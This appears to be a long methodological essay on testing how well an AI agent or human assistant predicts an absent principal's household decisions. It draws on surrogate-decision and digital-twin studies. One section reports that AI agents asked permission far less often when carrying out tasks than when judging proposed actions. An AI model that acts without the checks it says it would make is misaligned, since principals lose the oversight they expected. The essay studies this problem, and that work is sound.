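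*Advance directives for future dementia can be modified by a brief video* reaches a similar conclusion about medical wishes, and warns against blanket refusals such as no life-saving measures in case of dementia. When given specific cases, people were much more willing to accept a low-risk treatment likely to save their lives than a risky one with less chance of success. In the same experiment, a short video about the possibility of living well with dementia changed what people wrote, which shows how easily the presentation of a question can shape the answer. On a principal's cards, "a weekend by the sea" and "two early flights and a hotel" could describe the same trip and get different answers. It is usually safest to use the wording of a real invitation, with the names and dates changed.

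### When the real decision arrives

Even with a clear, neutral card, she has to imagine the decision, and she may choose differently when it is real. *Design of, and enrollment in, the palliative care communication research initiative* explains that people facing a medical decision for the first time often start with uninformed or hypothetical preferences, which change as they learn more. Patients with advanced cancer are far more likely to move from wanting aggressive treatment to wanting comfort than the reverse. Some comfort care will therefore look like a mismatch with an early record even though the patient had come to want it.

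A principal can test how well her cards predict her own decisions before she leaves. In May she fills in cards for 20 decisions that are about to reach her, puts them away, and then makes the decisions as usual. If only 16 cards match her decisions, even a proxy who always did what she would have done might match only about 80 percent of her cards. The scorer should also look at how the other four differed. If she wrote that she would dispute small overcharges and then paid them all, her June cards on overcharges probably overstate how much she wants the assistant to dispute them.

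### Keeping the answers from the proxy

The principal's assistant runs her inbox, so he could read the cards if she emailed them to herself. An AI agent with access to her files could read them on her laptop, and if she drafts them with the same AI service that will act for her, it may remember the conversation. It is safer to keep the cards on paper in a friend's drawer. The friend shouldn't discuss them with the assistant, and the principal also has to be careful about what she tells him. If thinking about a card prompts her to give him advice about Lisbon, the advice may be useful, but that card no longer tests what he could work out for himself.

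A scorer can check for leaks by including some answers that people who know the absent person wouldn't expect, such as refusing an old friend's invitation. Suppose ten of the 40 cards have such answers. A proxy who relies on her habits should do worse on those ten than on the other 30. If he matches nine of the ten but only 20 of the 30, he may know her better than her friends do, but he has more likely seen the cards.

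## Comparing the proxy and the principal blind

Once the principal has sealed her answers, the proxy can answer the same cases separately, and a scorer can count how often the two agree. Medical researchers have tested families this way for decades. When a patient can't decide about her own treatment, doctors turn to a surrogate, usually a relative, who is supposed to make the choice she would have made.

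### How well families predict

Shalowitz, Garrett-Mayer and Wendler (2007), in *How Should Treatment Decisions Be Made for Incapacitated Patients, and Why?*, quote a typical scenario. The patient imagines that a major stroke has left her in a coma and on a breathing machine, and that after a few months her doctor thinks she is unlikely to wake up. She says whether she would want doctors to try to revive her if her heart stopped, and the surrogate separately predicts her answer.

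*The accuracy of surrogate decision makers* (2006), an earlier paper by the same researchers, pooled 16 of these studies. Across the studies, 2,595 pairs of patients and surrogates gave 19,526 pairs of answers to 151 scenarios. Surrogates predicted the patient's answer correctly about 68 percent of the time. They were no more accurate when the patient had chosen them or had discussed her wishes with them beforehand.

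The 68 percent match rate is free of the distortions that affect approval, because nobody in these studies had an outcome to be pleased or sorry about. Its main weakness is that the scenarios are hypothetical. Researchers can't ask a patient in a coma what she wants, so they ask people to imagine being in a coma and compare their answers with their surrogates' predictions. Shalowitz and colleagues add that the figure may be too high, because surrogates in a real hospital have to follow complicated medical facts while stressed and grieving.

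They also tried replacing the surrogates with a simple rule that used no information about the individual patient and that a stranger could have guessed from opinion polls. It predicted that a patient would want life-saving treatment if there was at least a 1 percent chance that she would end up able to reason, remember and communicate, and would otherwise refuse it. On the scenarios that allowed a comparison, which were probably easier than average, the rule was right 78.5 percent of the time and the surrogates 78.4 percent, so knowing the patient apparently did not make the surrogates more accurate than the rule.

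Later research gives similar figures. Clayton, Supiano and colleagues (2024), in *Advance Care Planning in the Context of Dementia*, found a median accuracy of 71 percent across studies of dementia care, with about half between 64 and 75 percent. But in five of the articles they reviewed, surrogates who had taken part in planning the patient's care predicted better, so it is too early to conclude that talking doesn't help.

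AI systems also score around 70 percent. *Machine Learning-Based Patient Preference Prediction* (2025) describes models trained on survey data from 1,811 Swiss people. The best model correctly predicted whether someone would want resuscitation 70.6 percent of the time, more often than the person's partner did. Cheng, in *Can Large Language Models Predict Patient Treatment Choices?*, reports about 70 percent for GPT-4, which is now an old model. *When Can LLM Digital Twins Reduce Human Measurement?* (2026) cites 71.7 percent for "digital twins", AI models that answer as a particular person would, each built from more than 500 of that person's responses. These studies asked different questions, so the similar scores don't mean the systems are equally good. None shows how well an agent would handle one principal's invitations and repairs.

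### A blind test for an AI proxy

The hospital design needs only a few additions to work for an AI agent that makes household decisions. The scorer should first write down the target and what will count as a match, because the scoring rule can change the result greatly. *I Wish I Knew* (Meier, Wieczorek and colleagues, 2025) analysed answers from 667 Swiss people over 50 who had rated how important 11 things, such as choosing where to die, would be to their partner at the end of life. On average, they gave exactly the partner's own rating for 5.1 of the 11. If "very important" counts as a match for "important", the average rises to 8.6. Both rules are reasonable, so a scorer who chooses between them afterwards can report either 46 percent or 78 percent. For household decisions, the scorer has to decide beforehand whether the ten o'clock train matches the nine o'clock, and how to score a matter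 that the agent would have left until September and the principal would not.

The scorer should also tell the agent to predict the principal's choice, not to choose what it thinks is best for her. *Prediction of life-story narrative for end-of-life surrogate's decision-making is inadequate* cites a review in which surrogates were more accurate when researchers gave them this instruction. They were also more accurate when the scenarios were extreme and when they had to choose one option, so the scorer needs to decide in advance whether to allow "I don't know" as an answer.

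Next, the scorer numbers all the decisions and has a computer draw the sample. If the agent or the principal picks the sample, easy decisions may raise the score. For example, in a study of stroke treatment, also called *The accuracy of surrogate decision makers*, patients and surrogates agreed 96 percent of the time on whether the patient would want a clot-dissolving drug or no treatment, because almost everyone chose the drug. Across all four scenarios, they agreed 76.5 percent of the time.

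The proxy and the principal then need the same facts. Clayton and colleagues describe a trial in which some surrogates saw a video of a patient with advanced dementia and others only heard a description. Everyone who saw the video predicted the patient's wishes correctly, compared with a third of the others. With just 14 pairs, the trial is weak evidence, but it suggests that a proxy who knows the person well can still fail because he doesn't understand the situation. The scorer can write a page about each decision, using only emails and receipts that existed at the time, and give the same page to the principal and the agent. In the Lisbon case, whether the page mentions her sister's move depends on whose facts the scorer decided to count when he set the target.

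The proxy and the principal should each record a choice before seeing the other's. Meier and colleagues warn that some of their couples may have filled in the questionnaire together, which would make them look better informed than they were. The scorer can avoid this by collecting dated answers from each separately.

### Whether people had seen their twin's answers

A test can look blind without being fully blind. In *Redefining Research Crowdsourcing*, Chan, Di and colleagues (2025) built digital twins of 88 paid online survey takers. Each person answered 25 questions about their background and completed three opinion surveys. The twin then predicted their answers to 43 more questions on a seven-point scale. If it was more than 75 percent confident, it filled in the answer; otherwise, it left the question to the person. Afterwards, people also answered the questions the twin had filled in.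 Chan and colleagues say that people could see the twin's prediction only after answering.

But those questions had already appeared in the earlier survey, marked as completed by the twin, on a page that held both the twin's responses and the person's. Some people may therefore have seen the twin's answers before giving their own. The twin's average error was 0.97 points on the questions it had filled in and 1.47 on those it had left to the person, for which it made predictions in the background.

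The twin may have been right to be confident. People may also have repeated answers they had seen, and we can't tell from these two averages how much each explanation contributed. The 1.47 comes from a blind comparison, but only on the questions where the twin was least sure. Chan and colleagues could have avoided the problem by having people answer all 43 questions before the twin filled in any.

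### Judging whether two answers match

Many household decisions have more than two possible answers. Asked to give a talk, the principal might write, "Sorry, I'm away, but do ask me next spring." The agent might write, "Unfortunately she cannot attend, though she would welcome a future invitation." Someone who doesn't know which answer is whose should decide whether these match. A judge who likes the agent and knows which answer it wrote may read that answer generously.

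People can often recognise AI prose, so before the judge sees the two answers, a helper should reduce each one to the action it describes, such as "declines, invites them to ask again", and put them in random order. Removing the original wording also prevents an agent from scoring well just because it sounds like the principal. In *Can Your AI Twin Meet People for You?* (2026), AI twins held conversations on their owners' behalf and then rated the people they had met. The weak point was the twins' judgment after the conversations rather than the conversations themselves. Their ratings had a correlation of only about 0.23 with their owners' ratings, on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is no relationship.

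Exact comparison by software is too strict. *DelegationBench* (Pochampally, 2026) tested AI agents on small office and household tasks, such as moving a meeting or deleting a file, and checked whether each action was the intended one. A program that required every detail to be identical accepted 59 percent of the actions that used the right tool. Two people then judged a sample of 200 actions without knowing which model had produced each one or whether the program had accepted it. Pochampally estimated from their verdicts that 94 to 96 percent of the actions were equivalent to the intended ones. Most of the program's rejections concerned formatting.

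The two reviewers agreed on 97 percent of the sample. They also agreed that six actions were safer than the intended ones but not equivalent. A scorer should likewise not count a safer action as a match, such as when the agent buys a refundable fare and the principal would have bought the cheap one.

### Three ways to collect the principal's answers

The principal can write her answers on the sealed cards before she leaves. If the agent answers the same cards in June, she finds out how well it predicts her answers while she can still decide what to entrust to it. But the cards, like the hospital studies, cover only imagined decisions.

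In a trial run, the principal handles her own affairs as usual for the six weeks before her departure. The agent receives a copy of each message and logs what it would do, but it cannot act, so its mistakes do no harm. Neither sees the other's choices until the trial is over. Because the principal's choices have real consequences for her, the scorer can observe what she wanted at the time instead of reconstructing it. The log must record the agent's choice before her reply goes out, in case the agent can read her sent mail.

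The trial still differs from the summer in some ways. She may treat repairs differently when she is at home to let the plumber in. The agent's errors also can't compound during the trial, because her diary contains only her own choices. In July, an agent that wrongly accepts a dinner on Tuesday may have to refuse a better invitation for the same evening.

Showing the principal the agent's choices and asking her to correct the wrong ones would be less work than a blind comparison, but her silence is poor evidence that the choices match her own. *HABERMOLT* (Low, Duys and colleagues, 2026) describes a website where AI agents take part in public debates on behalf of their users, who can edit what their agents have submitted. Only eight of the 91 users with agents hosted on the site had ever revised one of their agent's opinions. Many of the other 83 may never have looked, so the lack of revisions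 doesn't show that their agents represented them perfectly.

If the principal is already back, the scorer can use blind re-decision. Before she opens her inbox or reads the list of 200 decisions, the scorer draws 40 of them and gives her the facts as they stood on the day, without saying what the agent did or what happened next. She decides each one afresh, and only then sees the list and says what she approves of. The order matters because she can't forget what she has read. Its advantage is that it covers decisions the agent actually faced, including a burst boiler that none of the cards covered.

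The principal will already know about some decisions because she can see their results, such as a grey sofa in her living room. After each answer, the scorer should ask whether she already knows what the agent did, and report the decisions she knew about separately. Dropping them without saying so would bias the sample towards small decisions, since large ones are the hardest to hide.

Even when blinded, the principal also decides by her current wishes, which may differ from those she had in July. She will still decline the Lisbon invitation because she is worn out, and still choose jazz if the agent has taught her to like it. Suppose the agent matched her earlier wishes in 24 of the 40 decisions, and she now prefers its choice in six of the other 16. If nothing else has changed, blind re-decision will show a match rate of 75 percent instead of 60. If she had instead turned against some of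 the 24 choices that matched her earlier wishes, the rate would be too low.

Researchers testing AI surrogates in hospitals face a harder version of this problem. *Should an AI copy of you help decide if you live* describes a plan by a researcher named Ahmad to test AI models on patient data from Harborview, a hospital in Seattle. Ahmad says he can verify a model's accuracy only if patients survive and can later confirm that it made the right choice. If a patient sees the model's choice before she confirms it, the result is an approval rate. It would be better to ask her first what she would have wanted, and then show her the model's answer. Even then, no one can hide the outcome of the treatment from her, because she has lived through it.

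A trial run is usually the best of the three methods for a principal deciding how much to delegate, with sealed cards used for the rare cases that won't come up in six weeks. Blind re-decision is better for judging a summer that is already over.

### Answers and actions

An AI agent that fills in cards only states what it would do, and may act differently when it has the chance. Pochampally gave ten AI models the same 48 scenarios in two forms. In one form, the model saw a proposed action, such as permanently deleting a file, and chose whether to act, ask for permission, ask for a missing fact or refuse. In the other, it received the user's request and simulated tools, and had to carry out the task, though it could ask the user a question instead of acting.

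Every model asked for permission less often when it had to act than when it gave a judgment. Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite asked in 47.5 percent of its judgments but 4.2 percent of its tasks, and Gemini 3.6 Flash in 40 percent and 6.7 percent. A principal who relied on the models' judgments would have expected them to ask far more often than they did.

Pochampally's results don't explain the drop, because the two forms differed in several ways. For example, the models doing the task had to construct their own action instead of seeing a proposed one. When a written policy settled whether to ask, the three models that Pochampally tested on this followed it almost perfectly, so a general inability to follow rules isn't the reason. The drop appeared where instructions didn't settle whether to ask, as is the case for most decisions that come up during a long absence.

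For an AI proxy, the scorer should compare the principal's choice with what the agent does. He can run the sampled decisions in a copy of her accounts, with pretend money and email that isn't delivered. In a trial run, he can let the agent go as far as pressing "send" and block the message there, instead of asking for its opinion. He should also keep the request in the form the agent will receive in actual use. When Pochampally put the same question in five equivalent ways, the share of cases in which a model chose to act varied by as much as 52.5 percentage points, though by only 4.2 for Claude Opus 4.8.

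An agent can also get a respectable score while ignoring what matters to the principal. After seeing all the scenarios, Pochampally wrote a crude rule that chose a response by looking for certain words. It agreed with the majority of three human annotators on 69 percent of the scenarios, more often than eight of the ten models did. But the scenarios included 48 pairs in which the two scenarios differed in one feature, such as whether the user could undo the action, and the rule gave different responses in only nine pairs.

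A scorer can borrow this idea by including a few paired cases. The principal wrote on her card that she would decline a talk abroad for $500 but accept for $2,000. If the agent declines both, it has probably learned that she usually says no, without learning why.

### How many decisions to compare

Suppose the scorer compares 40 randomly drawn decisions and finds 28 matches. The match rate is 70 percent, but a different 40 would probably have given a different figure. The usual margin of error, which is wide enough to include the true rate in about 19 samples out of 20, is

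1.96 × √(p(1 − p) / n),

where p is the observed match rate and n is the number of decisions. Here it is 1.96 × √(0.7 × 0.3 / 40) = 0.142, or about 14 percentage points, so the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 56 to 84 percent. Most people would delegate far more to an agent at the top of that range than to one at the bottom.

Halving the margin takes about four times as many decisions, because the margin is inversely proportional to the square root of n. At the same match rate, a margin of about 7 points would take 165 decisions. That is most of the 200 decisions in a three-month absence, and few principals will want to remake that many.

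She can compare fewer decisions if she only wants to know how the agent did this summer. The 200 decisions are then the whole population, so the margin is multiplied by √((200 − n) / 199). Comparing 40 decisions gives a margin of about 13 points instead of 14, but 91 are now enough for a margin of 7 points. If she wants to know how the agent will do next year, the original formula applies, which assumes that next year's decisions will be much like this year's. Both formulas also treat each decision as a separate test, so a dozen identical phone bills should not count as a dozen decisions.

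The margin is different if the scorer takes ten decisions of each kind, as with the sealed cards. Suppose the agent again has 28 matches out of 40, spread like this:

| Kind of decision | Share of all decisions | Matches |
|---|---|---|
| Bills | 60% | 8 of 10 |
| Invitations | 25% | 6 of 10 |
| Callers | 10% | 7 of 10 |
| Repairs | 5% | 7 of 10 |

Weighting each kind by its share gives 0.6 × 0.8 + 0.25 × 0.6 + 0.1 × 0.7 + 0.05 × 0.7, or 73.5 percent. The margin is now about 17 points, because bills make up most of the total and the scorer has tested only ten of them. The margin for each kind alone is 25 to 30 points, so the table is no evidence that the agent understands bills better than invitations. If one kind matters most to the principal, the scorer should take more of his sample from it.

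Small samples are just as unreliable for choosing between two proxies. Suppose an AI agent matches her on 32 of the 40 decisions and her human assistant matches her on 28. Only the decisions where exactly one of them matches her help show which is better. If the agent alone matches her on six and the assistant alone on two, the comparison depends on just eight decisions. Two equally good proxies would produce a split at least that uneven about 29 percent of the time.

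The simple formula fails for a perfect score because it gives a margin of zero. In one part of Pochampally's check, both reviewers accepted all 40 actions they judged. The Wilson interval, a better method, gave a range of 91 to 100 percent for the true rate. An agent that matches the principal on 40 decisions out of 40 could therefore go against her wishes about 17 times in a summer of 200 decisions.

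## Reading a match rate against guessing and the principal's own inconsistency

Suppose a scorer has compared enough decisions to be confident that an assistant's match rate is about 80 percent. That is poor if a stranger using common sense would have matched the principal 85 percent of the time, but excellent if the principal, asked the same questions twice, would have given the same answer only 80 percent of the time. The scorer therefore also needs to know how often a stranger would match the principal and how often the principal would repeat her own answers.

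### Easy decisions and kappa

In the stroke study mentioned earlier, patients and surrogates agreed 96 percent of the time on whether the patient should have a clot-dissolving drug or no treatment. *The accuracy of surrogate decision makers* gives the answers of all 200 pairs:

| | Patient chose the drug | Patient refused it |
|---|---|---|
| Surrogate chose the drug | 191 | 4 |
| Surrogate refused it | 4 | 1 |

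Patient and surrogate agreed in 192 of the 200 pairs, or 96 percent. But 195 of the patients wanted the drug, so a stranger who chose it for everyone would have matched 97.5 percent. The surrogates identified only one of the five patients who refused.

Cohen's kappa is a standard measure of agreement beyond chance. The formula is

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement),

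where chance agreement is what we would expect if the surrogates' answers had nothing to do with the particular patient. Here 97.5 percent of patients and 97.5 percent of surrogates chose the drug. By chance, both would choose it in 0.975 × 0.975 of the pairs and both would refuse it in 0.025 × 0.025 of them, which adds up to 0.951. Kappa is therefore (0.96 − 0.951) / (1 − 0.951), or 0.18 before rounding the chance figure. The surrogates got less than a fifth of the way from chance to perfect agreement.

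The stranger who always chooses the drug has a kappa of zero, despite matching more patients than the surrogates did. Kappa measures whether someone can tell one case from another, so it is the wrong measure for a principal who only wants as few mismatches as possible.

The surrogates did no better against guessing in the other three scenarios:

| Choice | Surrogates' match rate | Always giving the commonest answer | Kappa |
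|---|---|---|---|
| Drug or no treatment | 96% | 97.5% | 0.18 |
| Drug or a procedure to remove the clot | 87% | 90.5% | 0.07 |
| Drug or a standard clinical trial | 74% | 78.5% | 0.11 |
| Drug or a trial that favours the treatment doing better | 49% | 58% | −0.02 |

This comparison is slightly unfair to the surrogates because it takes the most common answer from the patients' own replies. Few people could have known beforehand that a small majority would join the second kind of trial, though anyone could have guessed that most patients would want the drug. A scorer should choose the guessing rule before seeing the principal's answers. The rule might be "pay it" for bills and, for invitations, whatever the principal did most often last summer.

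The stroke researchers warn against relying on kappa here. When nearly everyone gives the same answer, kappa's estimate of chance agreement is so high that kappa itself can be low even though mismatches are rare. Statisticians call this the kappa paradox. The researchers also report AC1, which estimates chance agreement as 2q(1 − q), where q is the overall share of people choosing the drug. That estimate is only 0.049 here, and AC1 is 0.96.

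The two measures suit different purposes. AC1 reflects that almost all of these patients would have got what they wanted, while kappa reflects how little sign there was that surrogates knew who would refuse. But with only five refusals, kappa is very unstable. If the one surrogate who correctly predicted a refusal had chosen the drug instead, kappa would have been −0.02, and if one more had predicted a refusal correctly, it would have been 0.35. Whichever measure a scorer uses, finding out whether a proxy can recognise the exceptions requires a sample with more of them.

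### Credit for near misses

Guessing does even better when a score gives partial credit. In *Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors*, Peng, Gui and colleagues (2025) ran 19 new studies on people who had already answered more than 500 questions, and had an AI twin of each person answer the same studies. They divided the distance between the twin's answer and the person's by the range of the scale, then subtracted the result from 1. If the person says 5 on a scale from 1 to 7 and the twin says 6, the twin scores 0.83.

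The twins' accuracy averaged 0.748, but random answers scored 0.629. The same AI model scored 0.734 when it knew nothing about the person and 0.746 when it knew only demographic facts such as age, income and political party. Giving it hundreds of the person's other answers therefore added almost nothing to accuracy.

The extra information did help the twins rank people. Suppose two people rate their lack of control over their lives at 2 and 4. A twin that knows only their demographics might say 3 for both, while a better informed one might say 3 and 5. Each answer is still one point off, but the second pair is in the right order. Even the ranking was weak, though, with a correlation between twins and people of 0.20 with all the information and 0.15 with demographics alone. Ranking a principal correctly among others is also of little use to her, because she needs her own assistant's answer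 to be right.

### People's own answers two weeks later

Park, Zou and colleagues (2024), in *AI Simulations Grounded in Rich Self-Reports Increase Accuracy and Reduce Distortion*, measured both guessing and consistency. An AI interviewer talked to 1,052 American adults for about two hours each. The participants then answered questions from the General Social Survey, a long-running survey of American attitudes and circumstances, and answered them again two weeks later. In the current version of the study, the AI model Claude Opus 5.5 simulates each person without seeing the answer it has to predict.

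On 150 questions, picking the sample's most common answer matched people's answers 59.3 percent of the time. Simulations given only demographic facts matched 60.4 percent of the time, and those given the interview and the person's other survey answers matched 72.8 percent. When asked again two weeks later, the people themselves gave the same answer 79.5 percent of the time (their retest agreement).

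There are two common ways to adjust a match rate for these figures. One divides it by retest agreement. The other asks how far the proxy got from guessing towards retest agreement:

(match rate − guessing) / (retest agreement − guessing).

For the best simulations, the second formula gives (72.8 − 59.3) / (79.5 − 59.3), or 67 percent.

| | Match rate | Share of retest agreement | Share of the distance from guessing to retest agreement |
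|---|---|---|---|
| Commonest answer | 59.3% | 75% | 0% |
| Simulation from demographics | 60.4% | 76% | 5% |
| Simulation from interview and surveys | 72.8% | 92% | 67% |
| Same people two weeks later | 79.5% | 100% | 100% |

The first adjustment measures how much accuracy is lost by using the simulation instead of an answer the person gave two weeks earlier. A principal could use it to decide whether her assistant should answer a new question or wait until it can ask her. But a guess made with no knowledge of the person scores 75 percent on it. The second adjustment better measures how much the proxy has learned about her, and by that measure the demographic simulation had learned almost nothing.

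The 85 percent figure from the 2024 version of the study was the simulations' match rate divided by retest agreement, as Peng and colleagues point out, but people widely quoted it as the share of answers the simulations got right. In the current version, interview simulations using the older model GPT-4o have a raw match rate of 66 percent, or 83 percent of retest agreement.

The second adjustment depends heavily on what counts as guessing. Random answers matched only 35 percent of the time, and if that rate were the baseline, the demographic simulation would score 57 percent instead of 5 percent. A scorer who reports the adjusted figure should therefore state the guessing rule.

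A principal still needs the raw match rate alongside either adjustment to estimate how many mismatches to expect. If her 200 decisions were as predictable as these survey questions, the best simulation would differ from her answers about 54 times, and always guessing the most common answer would differ about 81 times. Her own answers from two weeks earlier would differ about 41 times.

Household decisions may well be less predictable, especially when money is involved. Park and colleagues also had people play five games for real money, in which they chose, for example, how much to give a stranger. On a scale from 0 to 1, the best informed simulations, which drew on a two-hour interview and a long survey, were off by 0.29 on average. Guessing the sample's average choice for everyone was off by 0.28, so the simulations did no better than guessing. People's own choices two weeks later differed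 from their original ones by 0.21. An AI agent that describes its principal's opinions well may still be unable to predict how she would spend $300.

### A proxy that is more consistent than the principal

A proxy's match rate can be higher than the principal's retest agreement. Retest agreement compares two of the principal's answers, and she may have slipped in either of them. Only one of her answers is used in a match, and the proxy's answer it is compared with may contain no slip.

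Suppose every question has two options and the principal has a stable preference on each. With probability e she gives the wrong answer by accident, independently each time. Her two answers agree if she slips neither time or both times, so

retest agreement = (1 − e)² + e².

If the principal's retest agreement is 79.5 percent, e, the chance that she slips on any one answer, is about 11.6 percent. A proxy who knew all her stable preferences would match her whenever she didn't slip, which is about 88 percent of the time and more often than she matches her own earlier answers.

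The 88 percent limit applies if she is equally likely to slip on every question. At the other extreme, she might have firm views on 59 percent of the questions and answer the rest at random. Her retest agreement would still be 79.5 percent, but the best possible match rate would also be 79.5 percent, because nobody can predict random answers. If her slips are independent, the true limit lies between these two figures, and it is closer to 79.5 percent the more her inconsistency is concentrated in questions she is indifferent about, rather than spread evenly across all of them.

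Memory can lower the limit further. If she slips on 20 percent of the questions but often remembers her first answer and repeats the slip, her retest agreement could still be 79.5 percent, while a perfect proxy would match only 80 percent of her answers. Park and colleagues suspect that memory had some effect, because their participants were more consistent over two weeks than the General Social Survey's panels would suggest, even after allowing for real changes of opinion in those panels. A lasting change of mind between the two answers would instead lower retest agreement without any slip.

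Their 79.5 percent covers questions with various numbers of options. On the 52 questions with only two, retest agreement was 88.4 percent and the best informed simulation matched 83.8 percent. If every answer were equally likely to be a slip, a proxy who knew everyone's stable preferences could match about 94 percent of those answers, so the simulation has more room for improvement than a comparison with 88.4 percent suggests. On the 18 questions whose options have no natural order, another AI model trained on other participants' answers to the same questions matched 85.7 percent, very close to the retest agreement of 86.0 percent. It is mathematically possible for a better model to exceed retest agreement.

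### Measuring one principal's consistency

A principal can find her own retest agreement by answering her sealed cards twice before she leaves. She should wait at least two weeks between rounds, answer the cards in a different order the second time, and not look at her first answers. If she gives the same answer on 32 of 40 cards, her retest agreement is 80 percent.

Other people's consistency is a poor substitute for the principal's own. In the study by Park and colleagues, the simulations were least accurate for people with little education or very low incomes, whose own answers also changed most over the two weeks. An assistant who moves from a decisive employer to an indecisive one can expect a lower match rate even if he understands both equally well.

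With only 40 cards, one match can change the adjusted score substantially. Suppose the guessing rule matches 24 cards, the assistant matches 28, and the principal matches herself on 32. The assistant's score is then 50 percent, halfway from guessing to retest agreement. One more match would raise it to 63 percent, and one fewer would lower it to 38 percent. The score becomes useless when guessing and retest agreement are close together, as they probably are for bills. It is better to report all three counts, so readers can see how few cards the score depends on.

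### Decisions with higher stakes

So far every decision has counted equally, but a principal may care far more about a few of them. Suppose a mistake by the proxy would cost her $10 on each of 38 decisions and $500 on each of two others. One assistant, a careful bill payer, matches 36 of the small decisions and neither of the large ones. His match rate is 90 percent, but his mistakes cost her $1,020. Another assistant matches only 28 of the small decisions but both large ones. His match rate is 75 percent, and his mistakes cost her $100.

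When each decision is weighted by what a mismatch would cost, the first assistant's match rate is 26 percent and the second's is 93 percent. The principal should set the weights when she seals her answers, because after a bad outcome she may think the decision mattered more than it seemed to at the time. The scorer should apply the same weights to the guessing rule and to her retest agreement. People may think harder about a $500 decision than a $10 one and so answer it more consistently.

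A weighted score depends mostly on a handful of large decisions, so a random sample of 40 may contain too few of them. If there were only six that summer, the scorer should check all six and report them separately from the small ones.

The two possible mistakes on a question can also differ in seriousness. In the stroke study's first scenario, four surrogates refused a drug that the patient wanted and four accepted one that the patient would have refused. The match rate and kappa both count these mistakes equally, but a patient might much prefer one to the other.

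### Patterns of error in digital twins

Two proxies can have the same match rate even if one knows much more about the principal. Suppose ten of her 40 cards have answers that would surprise her friends. One proxy matches all 30 ordinary cards and none of the surprising ones, while another matches 24 ordinary cards and six surprising ones. Both score 75 percent, but the first could have done so without knowing anything about her in particular.

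AI twins tend to resemble the first proxy. *When Can Digital Personas Reliably Approximate Human Survey Findings?* (Jia, Sharma and colleagues, 2026) simulated members of a long-running Dutch survey panel from their earlier answers. In one of its two tests, GPT-5.4 matched people's later answers 48 percent of the time when given no information about them and 53 percent when given a profile and their most relevant past answers. The simulations did best on questions that most people answered alike and on people with common patterns of answers, and worst on people with rare patterns. An AI twin is therefore most likely to be wrong about a principal with unusual wishes, who has the most to gain from a proxy who knows her.

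The twins that Peng and colleagues built had the same weakness. Their answers varied less than people's did on 154 of 164 measures, and were on average closer to the answers of a model that knew nothing about the person than to the person's own. When they departed from the generic answer, they leaned towards what someone of the same age, income and politics might say. They were less accurate for people with less education or lower incomes. They were also more favourable to technology, better informed and more rational than the people they represented.

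Richer information helps with some of this. The best simulations by Park and colleagues agreed with the person 73 percent of the time and with the generic model 64 percent, whereas simulations based on demographics agreed more with the generic model than with the person. But the two studies differ in more than the amount of information. Park and colleagues used a newer model and predicted answers to a survey from other answers to the same survey, while Peng and colleagues asked about new subjects. A household proxy will face some questions similar to ones the person has already answered and some on new subjects.

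A near-perfect match between averages can hide these errors. Pew Research Center's *Can AI Stand In for Human Survey-Takers?* (2026) compared thousands of Americans with AI twins built from their profiles. Sixty percent of the people and 62 percent of the twins answered that abortion should be legal in all or most cases, but 11 percent of the people and none of the twins answered that it should be illegal in all cases. The twins also exaggerated what members of a group have in common. Among Hispanic adults, 43 percent answered that they were likely to follow the football World Cup, compared with 97 percent of their twins.

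The twins in that study usually avoided strong answers. In Pew Research Center's *How well synthetic polls capture the diversity of public opinion* (2026), 56 percent of people chose one of the two extreme answers when asked how well "keeps his promises" describes Donald Trump, but only 8 percent of twins did. The direction of the error depends on the model, since a different one that Pew Research Center tried on some of the questions gave more extreme answers than people did. The twins were also only about a quarter as likely as people to say they were not sure, which matters for a proxy that is supposed to recognise when to leave a decision until September.

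These comparisons cover whole populations, so they can't show how one principal's agent will err. To find out, the scorer can sort the agent's mismatches by direction. If in 11 of 12 mismatches the agent chose a milder option than the principal did, such as a polite query instead of a complaint, a single instruction may fix most of them. If the 12 have nothing in common, no single instruction will do that, although the match rate is the same.

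## Telling the proxy's error from the principal's change of mind

Suppose that before leaving home in June, the principal writes on a sealed card that her front door should stay black. In July, her assistant has a painter who is working on the house paint the door green. When a scorer asks her on her return in September, she says she wants it green. The assistant went against her June answer but matched her September one. The assistant may have noticed that she was tiring of black, or she may like green only because she came home to a green door.

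If he had left the door black and she had come home wanting green, the result would be just as ambiguous. He would have respected the wish she left with, but a more observant assistant might have realised in July that it was out of date.

### What each combination can mean

The table gives the four possible combinations when her June answer was black.

| Assistant's choice | Her September answer | What may have happened |
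|---|---|---|
| Black | Black | He judged her wishes correctly, or she would have come to prefer green if she had seen it |
| Green | Black | He made a mistake, or she wanted green for a few weeks in July and then changed back |
| Black | Green | He was faithful to her old wish, and she changed her mind either before he had to decide or afterwards |
| Green | Green | He foresaw the change, caused it, or made a mistake that happened to suit her later |

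Even a choice that goes against both answers may not be a mistake, because week five was the only time she would have accepted the Lisbon invitation.

Her June and September answers may also differ because she slipped in giving one of them. By the earlier formula for retest agreement, if she slips on one answer in ten, her answers will differ on 18 percent of two-option cards, or about seven out of 40, even if none of her wishes has changed. On each of those seven, the assistant's choice must match one of her two answers, so he will seem either faithful to her June answer or able to foresee her September one.

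### How often wishes change without a proxy

*Instability in End-of-Life Goals and Preferences of Patients Who Are Seriously Ill* (Murali, Poco and Malhotra, 2025) reviews 25 studies in which researchers repeatedly asked a total of 5,711 seriously ill patients what care they would want near the end of life. In ten of the studies, at least half of the patients changed their answer. The patients could still speak for themselves, so they were not reacting to a proxy's decisions, although doctors and relatives may well have influenced them.

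Murali and colleagues counted a patient as unstable if she changed her answer even once. By that definition, people will seem less stable the more often researchers ask them, even if their wishes never change. If everyone slips on one answer in ten, 18 percent of people will change at least once when asked twice, and 52 percent will when asked seven times, which is the most times any of the studies asked. That is an average rise of about 7 percentage points for each extra interview, which matches the 7-point rise Murali and colleagues found in the 15 better studies.

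This may be a coincidence, since the true figure could plausibly be anywhere from 2 to 12 points. Murali and colleagues think that patients' wishes really fluctuate, noting that changes were associated with patients' health, mood and understanding of their prognosis. But studies that followed patients for longer did not find more change, which is surprising if wishes drift steadily.

*The stability of treatment preferences among patients with advanced cancer* allows a rough comparison of the two explanations. Jabbarian, Maciejewski and colleagues (2019) asked 104 American patients whether they would prefer treatment that extended life or care that relieved pain. They asked again a month later, and then after two and three months with as many patients as they could. After one month, 84 patients (81 percent) gave the same answer, and the other 20 were split almost evenly between those who had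 switched to life extension and those who had switched to pain relief. Over the whole study, 71 patients (68 percent) never changed their answer, and one changed it at every interview.

If the changes in the first month were all slips, and patients went on slipping at the same rate, about 73 of the 104 should have given the same answer throughout. If the changes were all lasting, and patients went on changing their minds at the same rate, about 67 should have done so. The actual number, 71, is too close to both to show which explanation is right.

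### Why studies of stability disagree

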